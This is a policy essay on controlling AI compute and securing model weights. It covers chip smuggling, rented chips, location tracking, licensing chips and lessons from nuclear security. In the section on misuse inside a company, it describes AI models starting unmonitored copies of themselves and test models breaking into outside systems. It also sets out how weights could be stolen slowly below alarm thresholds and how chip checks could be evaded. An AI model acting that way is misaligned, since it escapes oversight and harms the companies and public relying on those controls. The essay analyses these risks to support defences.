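A thief can run a stolen model on one rented server, but needs thousands of chips to run it at a scale that would change a country's research. Anyone who secretly breaks a limit on training also needs many chips, and inspectors can't enforce the limit if they can't find those chips. A pause therefore depends on controlling compute even if nobody steals a model.

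### What 10,000 chips could do

Suppose a thief has 10,000 chips and a stolen model the size of DeepSeek V3, and runs it as in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, with 16 chips handling 64 requests at a time. If *N* is the number of chips, *g* the number that hold one copy of the weights and *b* the number of tasks each copy handles at once, then

tasks at once = (*N*/*g*) × *b* = (10,000/16) × 64 = 40,000.

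The thief could run 40,000 AI agents, four per chip. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours a week as 168,000 people with 40-hour jobs. This assumes that every chip works and that the thief accepts slow agents, since imec's server was slow even with one task per chip. If the model needed ten times as many chips for the same 64 tasks, the thief could run only 4,000 agents.

Controlling compute mainly limits large projects, such as a state's attempt to automate its research or train a forbidden model. A gang that wants to run a few dozen AI hackers needs only 16 chips, and no tracking system is likely to detect so few.

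### Smuggled chips

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an Nvidia H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.) The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

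At four tasks per chip, the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could run about 2.6 million agents. That is also about eight times the number of chips needed in the earlier breakout example, where 79,000 could train the forbidden model from scratch within a year. But the smuggled chips presumably have many owners, and no single project could easily gather them all.

Other evidence points the same way. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, so the gap is suggestive at most. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China use more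 than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, like an H100, that is over a million chips, well within Epoch AI's range.

In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace several routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Buyers can also hide behind companies in the US. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners.

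Even without smuggled chips, China would have a lot of compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that it had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, enough for almost five million agents. It can also apply to buy more. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (BIS (2026)). Export controls can therefore reduce how much a Chinese agency gets out of a stolen model, but they can't replace guarding the weights.

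### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia long denied that anyone was smuggling its most advanced chips into China. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as reported in NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Huang said that Nvidia had complied with all US export controls and had never knowingly diverted chips. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a supply chain in which other companies build the chips into computers and sell them to cloud providers and data centres. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had accused him in her opening statement of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia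 CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), senators asked most persistently about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He testified that he had never given her sensitive information and did not believe she was a spy.

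Nvidia tried to inspect Megaspeed's shipments, but Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Some shipments stayed in their boxes for weeks or months. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is investigating.

The testimony leaves little doubt that smuggling happens, but who is responsible remains unclear. If Nvidia did follow the law, hundreds of thousands of chips reached China anyway, so rules about the first sale are not enough.

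### Rented chips

A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad, in a country such as Malaysia, and use them over the internet. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

Running a stolen model on rented computers is riskier for the thief than running it on their own. The thief has to copy the weights onto another company's machines, and that company might recognise them, keep records or end the contract. Most of that risk disappears if the company is friendly to the thief or never checks what its customers run.

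### Misuse inside a company

An employee could run an unapproved project on a company's own chips without the weights or the chips leaving the building. A thousandth of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents could run about 6,800 agents at the same rate. Limits on outgoing data wouldn't reveal such a project, because it might send nothing out.

The user could also be an AI system. A model pursuing its own goals might start extra copies of itself that nobody monitors, and a model that already works on the company's machines has everything it would need within reach. In the incident described in Anthropic's August report, an agent started other agents without permission checks.

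In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached computer systems outside the companies and broke into some of them. These episodes don't show that the models wanted to escape, but test environments should contain a model whatever it is trying to do. If a model got out and obtained computing power elsewhere, most of its developer's controls would no longer work on it.

A company can make it harder to use chips secretly by matching every hour of chip time to an approved job and having a second person approve large jobs. It has to keep the records on systems that neither the researchers nor their agents can alter. Someone could still disguise a forbidden job as an approved one, so staff also need to check what a sample of jobs actually does.

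### Seizure and sabotage

A government or armed group could also take chips by force. Seizing a data centre would give it the chips and perhaps the models stored there, although the weights would be harder to extract if they were encrypted so that only those chips could decrypt them. American companies with data centres abroad depend on the host government to prevent such seizures, but that government could seize the data centres itself.

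Sabotage reduces the owner's supply of working chips without adding to the attacker's. A leading AI developer with twice as many chips as a rival could put half its effort into safety and still keep pace, but not after losing half its chips to sabotage. Spreading the chips over several sites limits the damage from any one attack, but leaves the owner with more sites and network links to protect.

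### Counting chips

An inventory records where every large group of chips is and who owns it. The manufacturer records each chip's serial number and buyer, later owners report any sale, and inspectors visit to check the list against the chips installed. Only partial inventories exist. Nvidia visits some customers after delivery, but Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggling is more than five times its lowest, which suggests that outsiders know little about where chips end up.

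Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a tenth of the 10,000 chips at a site are missing, checking 50 serial numbers at random has a 99.5 per cent chance of revealing at least one missing chip. The check works only if inspectors can open any box and arrive without much warning, since an owner with notice could borrow chips from another site. Owners could also use front companies or present fake equipment.

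The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, under which the Commerce Department could choose from several options, including on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones and gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. Congress is negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act, and Rehman expected a final text in December.

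### Checking cloud customers

A cloud provider can ask which company is renting its chips, who owns that company and what the work is for, much as a bank checks a new customer. ChinaTalk argues that without such checks the US government can't enforce its existing rules or know how people get around them.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives some providers a strong reason to do this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia,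 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the US.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed used in US export rules. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with about 50,000 high-end chips, so the threshold is about 760 chips. That many chips could run roughly 3,000 agents. If the customer had stolen a frontier model, the chips could also finish the 10^25 operations of further training in the earlier breakout example in a little over a year.

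A customer could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at every one. Splitting the chips this way would be awkward for training but would hardly matter for running separate copies of a finished model. Front companies are another weakness, because an exporter that doesn't know the real customer doesn't need a licence. The two California companies with Chinese owners suggest how easily a supplier can miss or ignore who controls a buyer.

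Congress has considered a firmer legal basis for restricting cloud rental of chips. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it among coming legislation on 4 December. While US export law became stricter about rented chips, the November rule formally removed a January 2025 export-control category for AI model weights, which the government had decided within months not to enforce.

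### Chips that report where they are

Someone can test a chip's location by measuring how long it takes to reply. In the basic design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × (reply time in milliseconds)/2.

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds to reply. Someone trying to disguise a chip's location can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster.

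Nvidia already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it combines signal delay with server data and covers more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November, three days before Huang testified, Nvidia announced that newer cloud companies outside the US would have to use it (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026), but it gave no starting date.

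The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says such location checks are accurate to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which warehouse it is in. A chip that is switched off can't reply, so an inspector would have to find out whether it had moved. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another machine reply from the approved location. Even a chip in the approved location may still be used by a forbidden customer over the internet.

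In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking is feasible (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but the company's own tool is good evidence that at least basic tracking works. The tool also weakens Huang's explanation that the supply chain is too complicated to follow.

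### Chips that refuse unapproved work

A stricter design would make each chip stop working unless it had a valid licence. An authority would sign a licence for a set period or amount of calculation, and the chip would check the signature and count down. Smuggled or seized chips would stop working when their licences ran out. The design might also limit how many other chips each one could connect to, which would hinder large training runs without affecting ordinary use. Such limits could restrain an AI system that had taken over a data centre's software, if the software couldn't change them.

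The chip can't detect a calculation's purpose, so a workable rule has to depend on quantities the chip can measure. Someone might evade that rule by dividing a large job into permitted pieces. A state with its own laboratories might also extract the keys or disable the check, and older chips would lack the check entirely.

Nvidia's GPU location tool does none of this. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, cautions readers against thinking of it as a remote shutdown system. The Chip Security Act's central requirement is also limited to detecting diversion. Chips already in use will remain in service for years, so even a law passed now would leave many of them uncontrolled.

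### Privacy, surveillance and off-switches

Checks on chips and customers can expose legitimate secrets. A supplier that checks the location of its chips learns where its customers keep their equipment. Companies applying to export H200-class chips to China under the January rule must list remote users in China and several other countries (BIS). A government could use such records to watch a political opponent's business or help a favoured competitor.

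Location checks can avoid much of this intrusion, because they measure how long a chip's signal takes to arrive and don't require anyone to see what the chip is calculating. A threshold of 760 chips also exempts individuals and nearly all small businesses. But better training methods will give governments reason to lower the threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty already sets its limit at 16 H100s, which would cover many university laboratories. Courts could restrict who sees the records and for what purpose, but this protects people only where courts are independent of the government.

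An off-switch creates a larger danger because the US could threaten to disable an ally's hospitals or banks in a trade dispute, and a hacker who stole the signing key might actually disable them. Foreign customers who feared this could buy Chinese chips instead, leaving the US with less control than before. The amount of smuggling suggests that even Chinese companies still find it hard to replace Nvidia's chips, so large numbers of customers seem unlikely to switch soon, but switching becomes easier as the alternatives improve.

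Engineers can reduce the risk by requiring several key-holders in different countries to agree before anyone refuses a licence. They can also make licences last longer. A six-month licence would give a hospital time to resolve a dispute before its chips stopped, but would let someone who seized a data centre keep using it for up to six months.

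## Nuclear material security as a model

Governments have guarded and counted plutonium and highly enriched uranium for decades, and many proposals for securing AI borrow from that experience. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction, compared with 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. Making either bomb material takes large industrial plants, so a group without them has to steal it or get it from someone who has it. A thief who copies a frontier model similarly avoids having to train one, which is the most expensive step.

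Two separate systems control nuclear materials. Each country arranges its own physical protection against theft and sabotage. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carry out safeguards, which are checks that a country isn't secretly turning civilian material into weapons.

### How countries protect the material

A government first decides what kind of attack a nuclear site has to defeat. It describes that attack in an official document called the design basis threat, which covers the attackers' numbers, weapons and skills, and any help from an insider. The American version includes well-trained attackers, vehicle bombs and hacking, though the details are secret. US rules don't require the operator of a civilian reactor to defend it against an enemy state, whereas SL5 would require an AI company to keep out a leading state's spies.

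Protection then depends on the type and amount of material. These are the international categories for material that hasn't been in a reactor, with uranium measured by its uranium-235 content:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
| Uranium, 20 per cent enriched or more | 5 kg or more | 1 to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
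| Uranium, 10 to 20 per cent enriched | None | 10 kg or more | 1 to 10 kg |
| Uranium, enriched to less than 10 per cent | None | None | 10 kg or more |

Category III material needs little more than controlled access, while Category I material needs a physical barrier, constant surveillance, trustworthy staff and guards who can quickly call for help.

At the most sensitive sites, nobody may handle nuclear material alone. American staff with access to it undergo background checks, drug and alcohol tests and psychological evaluations, and their managers watch for changes in behaviour. Inspectors also stage mock attacks, using lasers instead of bullets, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this at each commercial nuclear power plant at least every three years. Plants get advance notice, partly so that nobody mistakes the exercise for a real attack.

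### Counting kilograms

IAEA inspectors plan their work around a "significant quantity", which the agency defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which needs more enrichment before anyone can use it in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

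Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, explains that these figures allow for losses during manufacturing and are not the minimum for a bomb. The US Department of Energy (DOE) uses 4 kg for plutonium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, or roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. The official thresholds also reflect the IAEA's budget. Moore points out that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections, and the agency is chronically short of money.

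Inspectors also have to detect a loss before someone can use the material in a bomb. The IAEA estimates that making bomb parts takes 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 weeks from pure compounds of either, such as oxides, and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium.

To find a loss, operators compare their records with what they can measure:

material unaccounted for = (starting stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

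The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material should be zero in a store of sealed fuel rods. It is rarely zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because some material sticks inside the pipes and no instrument is perfectly accurate. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 per cent at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. For a plant that separates eight tonnes a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore take stock more than once a year at such plants, and also rely on cameras and seals.

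A thief can hide small thefts within this measurement error. Other methods on the IAEA's list include falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, and borrowing material from another site until the inspectors leave.

### What the Convention leaves to each state

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material dates from 1979 and took effect in 1987. Its protection requirements originally covered only civilian material in international transport. An amendment adopted in 2005 extended them to nuclear facilities and to material that a country uses, stores or moves within its borders.

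The amendment took effect in May 2016, after two thirds of the Convention's members had joined it. Many joined only days before that spring's nuclear security summit in Washington, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 15*. The IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025) counts 165 parties to the Convention and 138 to the amendment, and describes the two as the only binding international agreements on physically protecting civilian nuclear material and facilities. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists every nuclear-armed state except North Korea as a party.

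Governments still make most of the important decisions about nuclear security. The *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Centre for International Law, 2005) contains 12 principles, such as layered defences, a regulator independent of those who promote nuclear energy, and protection based on the current threat. Members have to apply them only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Each government assesses the threat itself, sets its own requirements and checks its own sites. It must tell other affected countries about a theft as soon as possible. Military material, which includes most of the world's highly enriched uranium, is exempt.

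The IAEA also publishes detailed, voluntary recommendations. The current edition, from 2011, was the first to recommend protecting digital systems, according to Bunn, Holgate and colleagues in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*. The recommendations are now due for an update, and NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, wants the new edition to draw on security practices in other industries.

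### The Podolsk theft

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Potter and Sokova (2002) call this the first significant case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union. Smirnov later described the theft in a Frontline interview, mistakenly titled *Yuri Smirnov*.

Smirnov weighed the uranium and kept the records himself. The plant accepted processing losses of about 3 per cent, but a careful worker could lose less and keep the difference, which Smirnov estimated at about 1 per cent a month. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he filled a small vial with about 60 grams. There were no radiation detectors at the exits and nobody searched his bag. He kept the uranium in a jar on his balcony.

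After three and a half months he had 1,538 grams, which contained about an eighteenth of a significant quantity of uranium-235. At that rate, he would have needed more than five years to steal a full significant quantity. The police caught him by chance. He was on his way to Moscow to look for a buyer when he met some neighbours at the station, and officers stopped the group because the neighbours had stolen batteries from their factory.

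Checks at hiring would probably not have helped. According to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, Smirnov had been a loyal employee for more than 25 years. He said he panicked when inflation wiped out the value of his salary, and he hoped to make $500 for a new refrigerator and stove. A second person at the scales or a detector at the door would have been more useful.

The US spent billions of dollars over the next two decades helping Russia and other former Soviet countries secure their material. The work included installing stronger doors, cameras and exit detectors, computerising records, and moving material into fewer buildings. In 1994 the US also flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. Both sides benefited, because terrorists could have used stolen uranium against either. But Russia kept Americans out of some of its most sensitive buildings, and it ended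 most of the cooperation around the end of 2014, after relations broke down over Ukraine.

A similar programme for AI could protect a rival's models from terrorists and criminals. It would be harder to arrange, because each country would also be making it harder for its own spies to reach its rival's models.

### Stealing weights a little at a time

A thief could also steal weights slowly enough to stay within a company's margin of error. At the illustrative limit of 0.1 megabytes a second used earlier, 8.6 gigabytes can leave a weight enclave each day. Suppose the security team ignores unexplained traffic below 3 per cent of that, the same share that Smirnov's plant wrote off. A thief could then take 260 megabytes a day without causing an alarm. For a two-terabyte model, the theft would take this long:

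| Compression | Data to steal | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 terabytes | 21 years |
| Sevenfold | 286 gigabytes | 3 years |
| Sixteenfold | 125 gigabytes | 16 months |
| Hundredfold | 20 gigabytes | 11 weeks |

Smirnov's uranium would have stayed just as useful for thousands of years, but a model soon becomes outdated. A copy that took 16 months to steal would be of little use to a rival six to eight months behind. The company therefore only needs to make the theft take longer than its lead. Of the cases in the table, only hundredfold compression, which is unproven, would let a thief finish within that lead under this limit.

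A thief also gains almost nothing from part of a model, whereas Smirnov could have sold his first vial. One defence that Brown and colleagues tested, rearranging the weights every few weeks, would make it harder to assemble a complete copy.

The security team should also track the running total. No single theft at Podolsk was large enough to stand out, but someone adding up the losses month after month might have noticed that they were always close to the maximum.

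### The break-in at Y-12

The uranium from Kazakhstan went to Y-12, a nuclear weapons complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through four fences there and defaced the building that stores the highly enriched uranium, but took none. They reached the building because two cameras were broken and the guards didn't follow their procedures (AIP's *Tough Questions on Weapons Lab Security Breach at House Hearing* covers the later hearing in Congress).

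The Y-12 site was spending about $150 million a year on security when it was breached. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to alarms and too much reliance on stopgaps when equipment was broken.

Favorable assessments had hidden these problems. According to Security Magazine's *Audit Finds Multiple Security Lapses at Y-12 Nuclear Facility*, the security contractor had judged its own security to be good, and government officials at the site had agreed. The contractor had also cut patrols after the government told managers to expect less money. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that officials had spent three years looking for ways to cut security costs and reduce federal oversight, and reconsidered only after the break-in.

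During a follow-up inspection a month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's security test in a guard's vehicle, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. Inspectors had to rewrite the test. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* reports that the site also spent more than $50 million upgrading its physical security without meeting a requirement to manage and integrate its security and access control systems.

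AI companies could easily repeat these mistakes. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code raises about 10,000 alerts a week, so its staff could also mishandle an important one. The draft SL5 standard would let a company's own security chief certify its buildings. At Y-12, even a separate government agency accepted a contractor's favorable assessment of itself.

### What carries over to weights

Most nuclear practices have some equivalent for weights, and several are already in use or in published proposals.

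| Nuclear practice | Closest equivalent for weights | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis threat | One of RAND's security levels | The EU's code lets each company name the attackers it will stop |
| Protection graded by type and quantity | Protection graded by what a model can do | Google DeepMind has recommended levels; the draft SL5 standard lets each company choose which models to cover |
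| Two-person rule | Two approvals for sensitive operations | Anthropic requires a second approval for access to weights; the draft goes further |
| Personnel reliability checks | Vetting in tiers | In the draft, but companies can't search intelligence files |
| Mock attacks | Hired hackers and staged thefts by insiders | Optional; a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring |
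| Detectors at exits | Limits on outgoing data | Anthropic limits the rate; the draft would build a limit into the hardware |
| Material accounting | No direct equivalent | Companies keep records of access and traffic |
| Binding convention | A treaty on protecting weights | None exists |

Nuclear security's personnel rules carry over best, because bribery and blackmail work much the same way whatever the target. Limits on outgoing data may even work better than exit detectors, since the limits slow a thief who gets past every alarm.

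AI models are harder to grade than nuclear material. Anyone with the right instruments can measure how much plutonium is in a container, but a company has to estimate how dangerous a model is from tests that may miss something. The company also has to keep reviewing the model's category, whereas 2 kg of plutonium stays in Category I. Users may find better ways to direct the model, as Mozilla did when looking for bugs, or an open-weight model may catch up and make the secret less valuable.

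### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that copying a model leaves the original in place, so the accounting formula gives zero whether or not someone has stolen the model.

A thief who steals one copy of a model can also make any number of others. Eight kilograms of plutonium might make one bomb, so a thief who wants ten bombs has to steal ten times as much. Police could put Smirnov's uranium back under guard, but nobody can recall a leaked model. A model can also be compressed, whereas nobody can reduce 8 kg of plutonium to 500 grams and still make the same bomb.

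Border controls do little to stop this kind of theft. Detectors can pick up radiation from plutonium in a lorry, but highly enriched uranium in a lead container, like Smirnov's, is much harder to find. Encrypted weights look like any other encrypted data, and a thief can send them abroad without crossing a border.

Unlike a nuclear power company, an AI company can also lose some of what it is protecting through ordinary sales. Electricity customers have no access to the fuel and can't extract uranium from the power they buy. An AI company's customers have no access to the weights either, but a rival among them can distil some of the model's abilities by training another model on its outputs.

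Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Private companies own most American nuclear power plants and operate them under licences from a regulator that sets the design basis threat and can shut the plants down. Governments could license AI companies similarly, although companies racing to release better models have more reason than power companies to resist delays.

### What could replace material accounting

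A company can't detect a theft by counting copies, but it can try to account for all the data that leaves:

data unaccounted for = data leaving the site − data that approved work explains.

The company can measure the first quantity exactly, unlike the amount of plutonium in a pipe. The second is uncertain because a thief can hide weights inside normal-looking answers, but checks like those in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* would reduce the uncertainty.

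This works much better for an internal model than for a public service. The popular service in the earlier example sends out three terabytes a day. If the company could account for 99 per cent of that, which is about the accuracy of plutonium accounting, a thief could take 30 gigabytes a day. At that rate, stealing a two-terabyte model compressed sevenfold would take less than ten days. To make the theft last eight months, the company would have to account for all but about 0.04 per cent of its traffic. The most accurate figure on the IAEA's list, for uranium enrichment plants, is 0.2 per cent.

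Companies can also keep a register of authorized copies and log every use of the keys that decrypt them. The log could reveal a key used at an unusual time or on the wrong machine. But neither record would show a copy that a thief had decrypted and taken away.

Ordinary material accounting works well for chips because, like sealed fuel rods, each has a serial number and the count should match the records exactly. Taking a chip also leaves the inventory one short, and whoever has it can use it for only one job at a time.

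### Who makes the comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues make much the same distinction. They compare AI chips to fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) and want governments to know where high-end chips are and whether obsolete ones are really out of use. They compare weights to other sensitive information, which governments protect by limiting access. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence.

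The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation as an AI policy in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread and that the cost of matching any given model keeps falling, so restrictions would be very hard to enforce. They would rather make society resilient to misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against trying to keep an ability rare for decades, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Their argument has less force against protecting a model for the few months that a staged release or a short lead requires. Dodge and Hochberg object to AI arms control because inspectors can't tell harmful uses from harmless ones. That objection matters little for preventing theft, since a company can stop someone from copying a file without knowing how they would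 use it.

### How slowly the rules came

Sixty years passed between the first atomic bombs and the adoption of the amendment that requires countries to protect civilian nuclear material at home. Change often followed a shock. American help for Russia followed the collapse of the Soviet Union and thefts such as Smirnov's. Countries agreed on the amendment four years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its preamble cites the worldwide escalation of terrorism. Officials reconsidered their cost-cutting at Y-12 only after a break-in there.

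The amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material took almost 11 years to come into force, and AI companies may not have that long. If governments adopted a similar agreement on model weights today and it took as long, it would take effect in late 2037, about a decade after OpenAI expects to have automated researchers. But an AI agreement could start with far fewer countries, since only a handful have companies that build frontier models. The rush to join the amendment before the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit also suggests that governments can move faster when their leaders are about to meet.

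Governments can also regulate companies at home without waiting for a treaty. They could set a design basis threat for the most capable models and have outsiders test the defences without warning. Technical details would need frequent updates, so they belong in rules that a regulator can change quickly. The IAEA's current recommendations are 15 years old, but AI can give attackers new abilities within a year.

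## Government involvement and nationalization

A government that set a design basis threat for AI models would decide the level of security that companies had to buy. Many security specialists expect governments to do much more, because companies have too little reason to pay for SL5 and can't obtain everything it requires.

### Who pays and who benefits

When a spy agency steals a model, the company loses some sales and part of its lead, but everyone else may lose far more if the agency uses the model to attack power grids or gain a military advantage. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues, argues that each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while society gets most of the benefit.

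The value of a security measure is the amount by which it reduces the chance of theft, multiplied by the loss a theft would cause. The country's loss includes both the company's and everyone else's, so the measure is worth more to the country than to the company. Suppose a $5 billion programme cuts the chance of theft from 40 to 20 per cent, and a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The programme is worth $10.4 billion to the country but only $0.4 billion to the company, which won't buy it unless the law requires it or someone else pays at least $4.6 billion. Either would get the programme adopted without the government running the company or its security.

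Companies can't buy some kinds of protection, because only a government can search intelligence files, run counterintelligence operations against foreign spies, or prosecute an applicant for lying on an official vetting form. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5 and suggest that companies may need official help through classified contracts, information sharing or new laws. Companies also need staff with security clearances to receive classified warnings about spies targeting them.

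Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and active support from national security agencies. Counting from July 2026, companies would reach SL5 in mid-2031 at the earliest, at least a year and a half after the SL5 Task Force's target.

### How far to trust the experts

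Only fourteen workshop participants scored the importance of each priority in the agenda, and seven other experts rated the difficulty. Partnerships between government and AI companies ranked sixth for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also takes account of difficulty. The detailed case for partnerships came from individual authors rather than from a vote. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments and could gain business from the recommendations. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper with the conflict in mind.

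The workshop polls that Dean used for AI 2027 asked more directly about government:

| Poll | Statement or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, 27 answers | A state will most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030 | 78 per cent agreed, 7 per cent disagreed |
| November 2024, 27 answers | No company will voluntarily reach SL5 unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps | 63 per cent agreed, 19 per cent disagreed |
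| November 2024, 27 answers | With more than $100 billion and top defence priority, an entire frontier AI project could reach SL5 in under six months | 22 per cent agreed, 56 per cent disagreed |
| January 2025, 10 people | How likely is it that 200 top researchers in a US government project, selected to avoid this, would include a spy or someone under coercion? | 51 per cent |
| January 2025, 10 people | If the US learned that China had stolen a model with a perfect score on a hacking test, how likely is it to intervene urgently and reach SL5 within six months? | 33 per cent |

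The second statement combines legal pressure with government help, so the answers don't show whether a law alone would be enough. The last question similarly combines the government's willingness to act with its ability to finish in six months. Both polls are unpublished, and the samples are far too small to represent the profession.

The answer about spies somewhat weakens the case for a government project. If each researcher is equally likely to be compromised, independently of the others, a 51 per cent chance of at least one spy among 200 researchers implies that about one researcher in 280 is compromised. Dean assumed one in 200 for an ordinary AI company. On these figures, government selection would remove few spies, and a government project would be safer mainly because fewer people would have access.

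### From advice to ownership

A government can help protect AI models without owning them. These arrangements run from the least state control to the most:

| Arrangement | Security it adds | Power it gives the government |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and threat warnings | Companies learn who is targeting them and how | Very little, though officials learn where companies are weak |
| Mandatory standards | Every company has to buy protection that none would buy alone | Inspecting companies, fining them and stopping those that fail |
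| Security contracts | Guarded buildings, staff clearances and tests by government hackers | The influence of a large customer, who can set conditions or leave |
| Supervised private projects | Permanent inspectors and counterintelligence officers inside the company | A veto over staff, training runs and releases |
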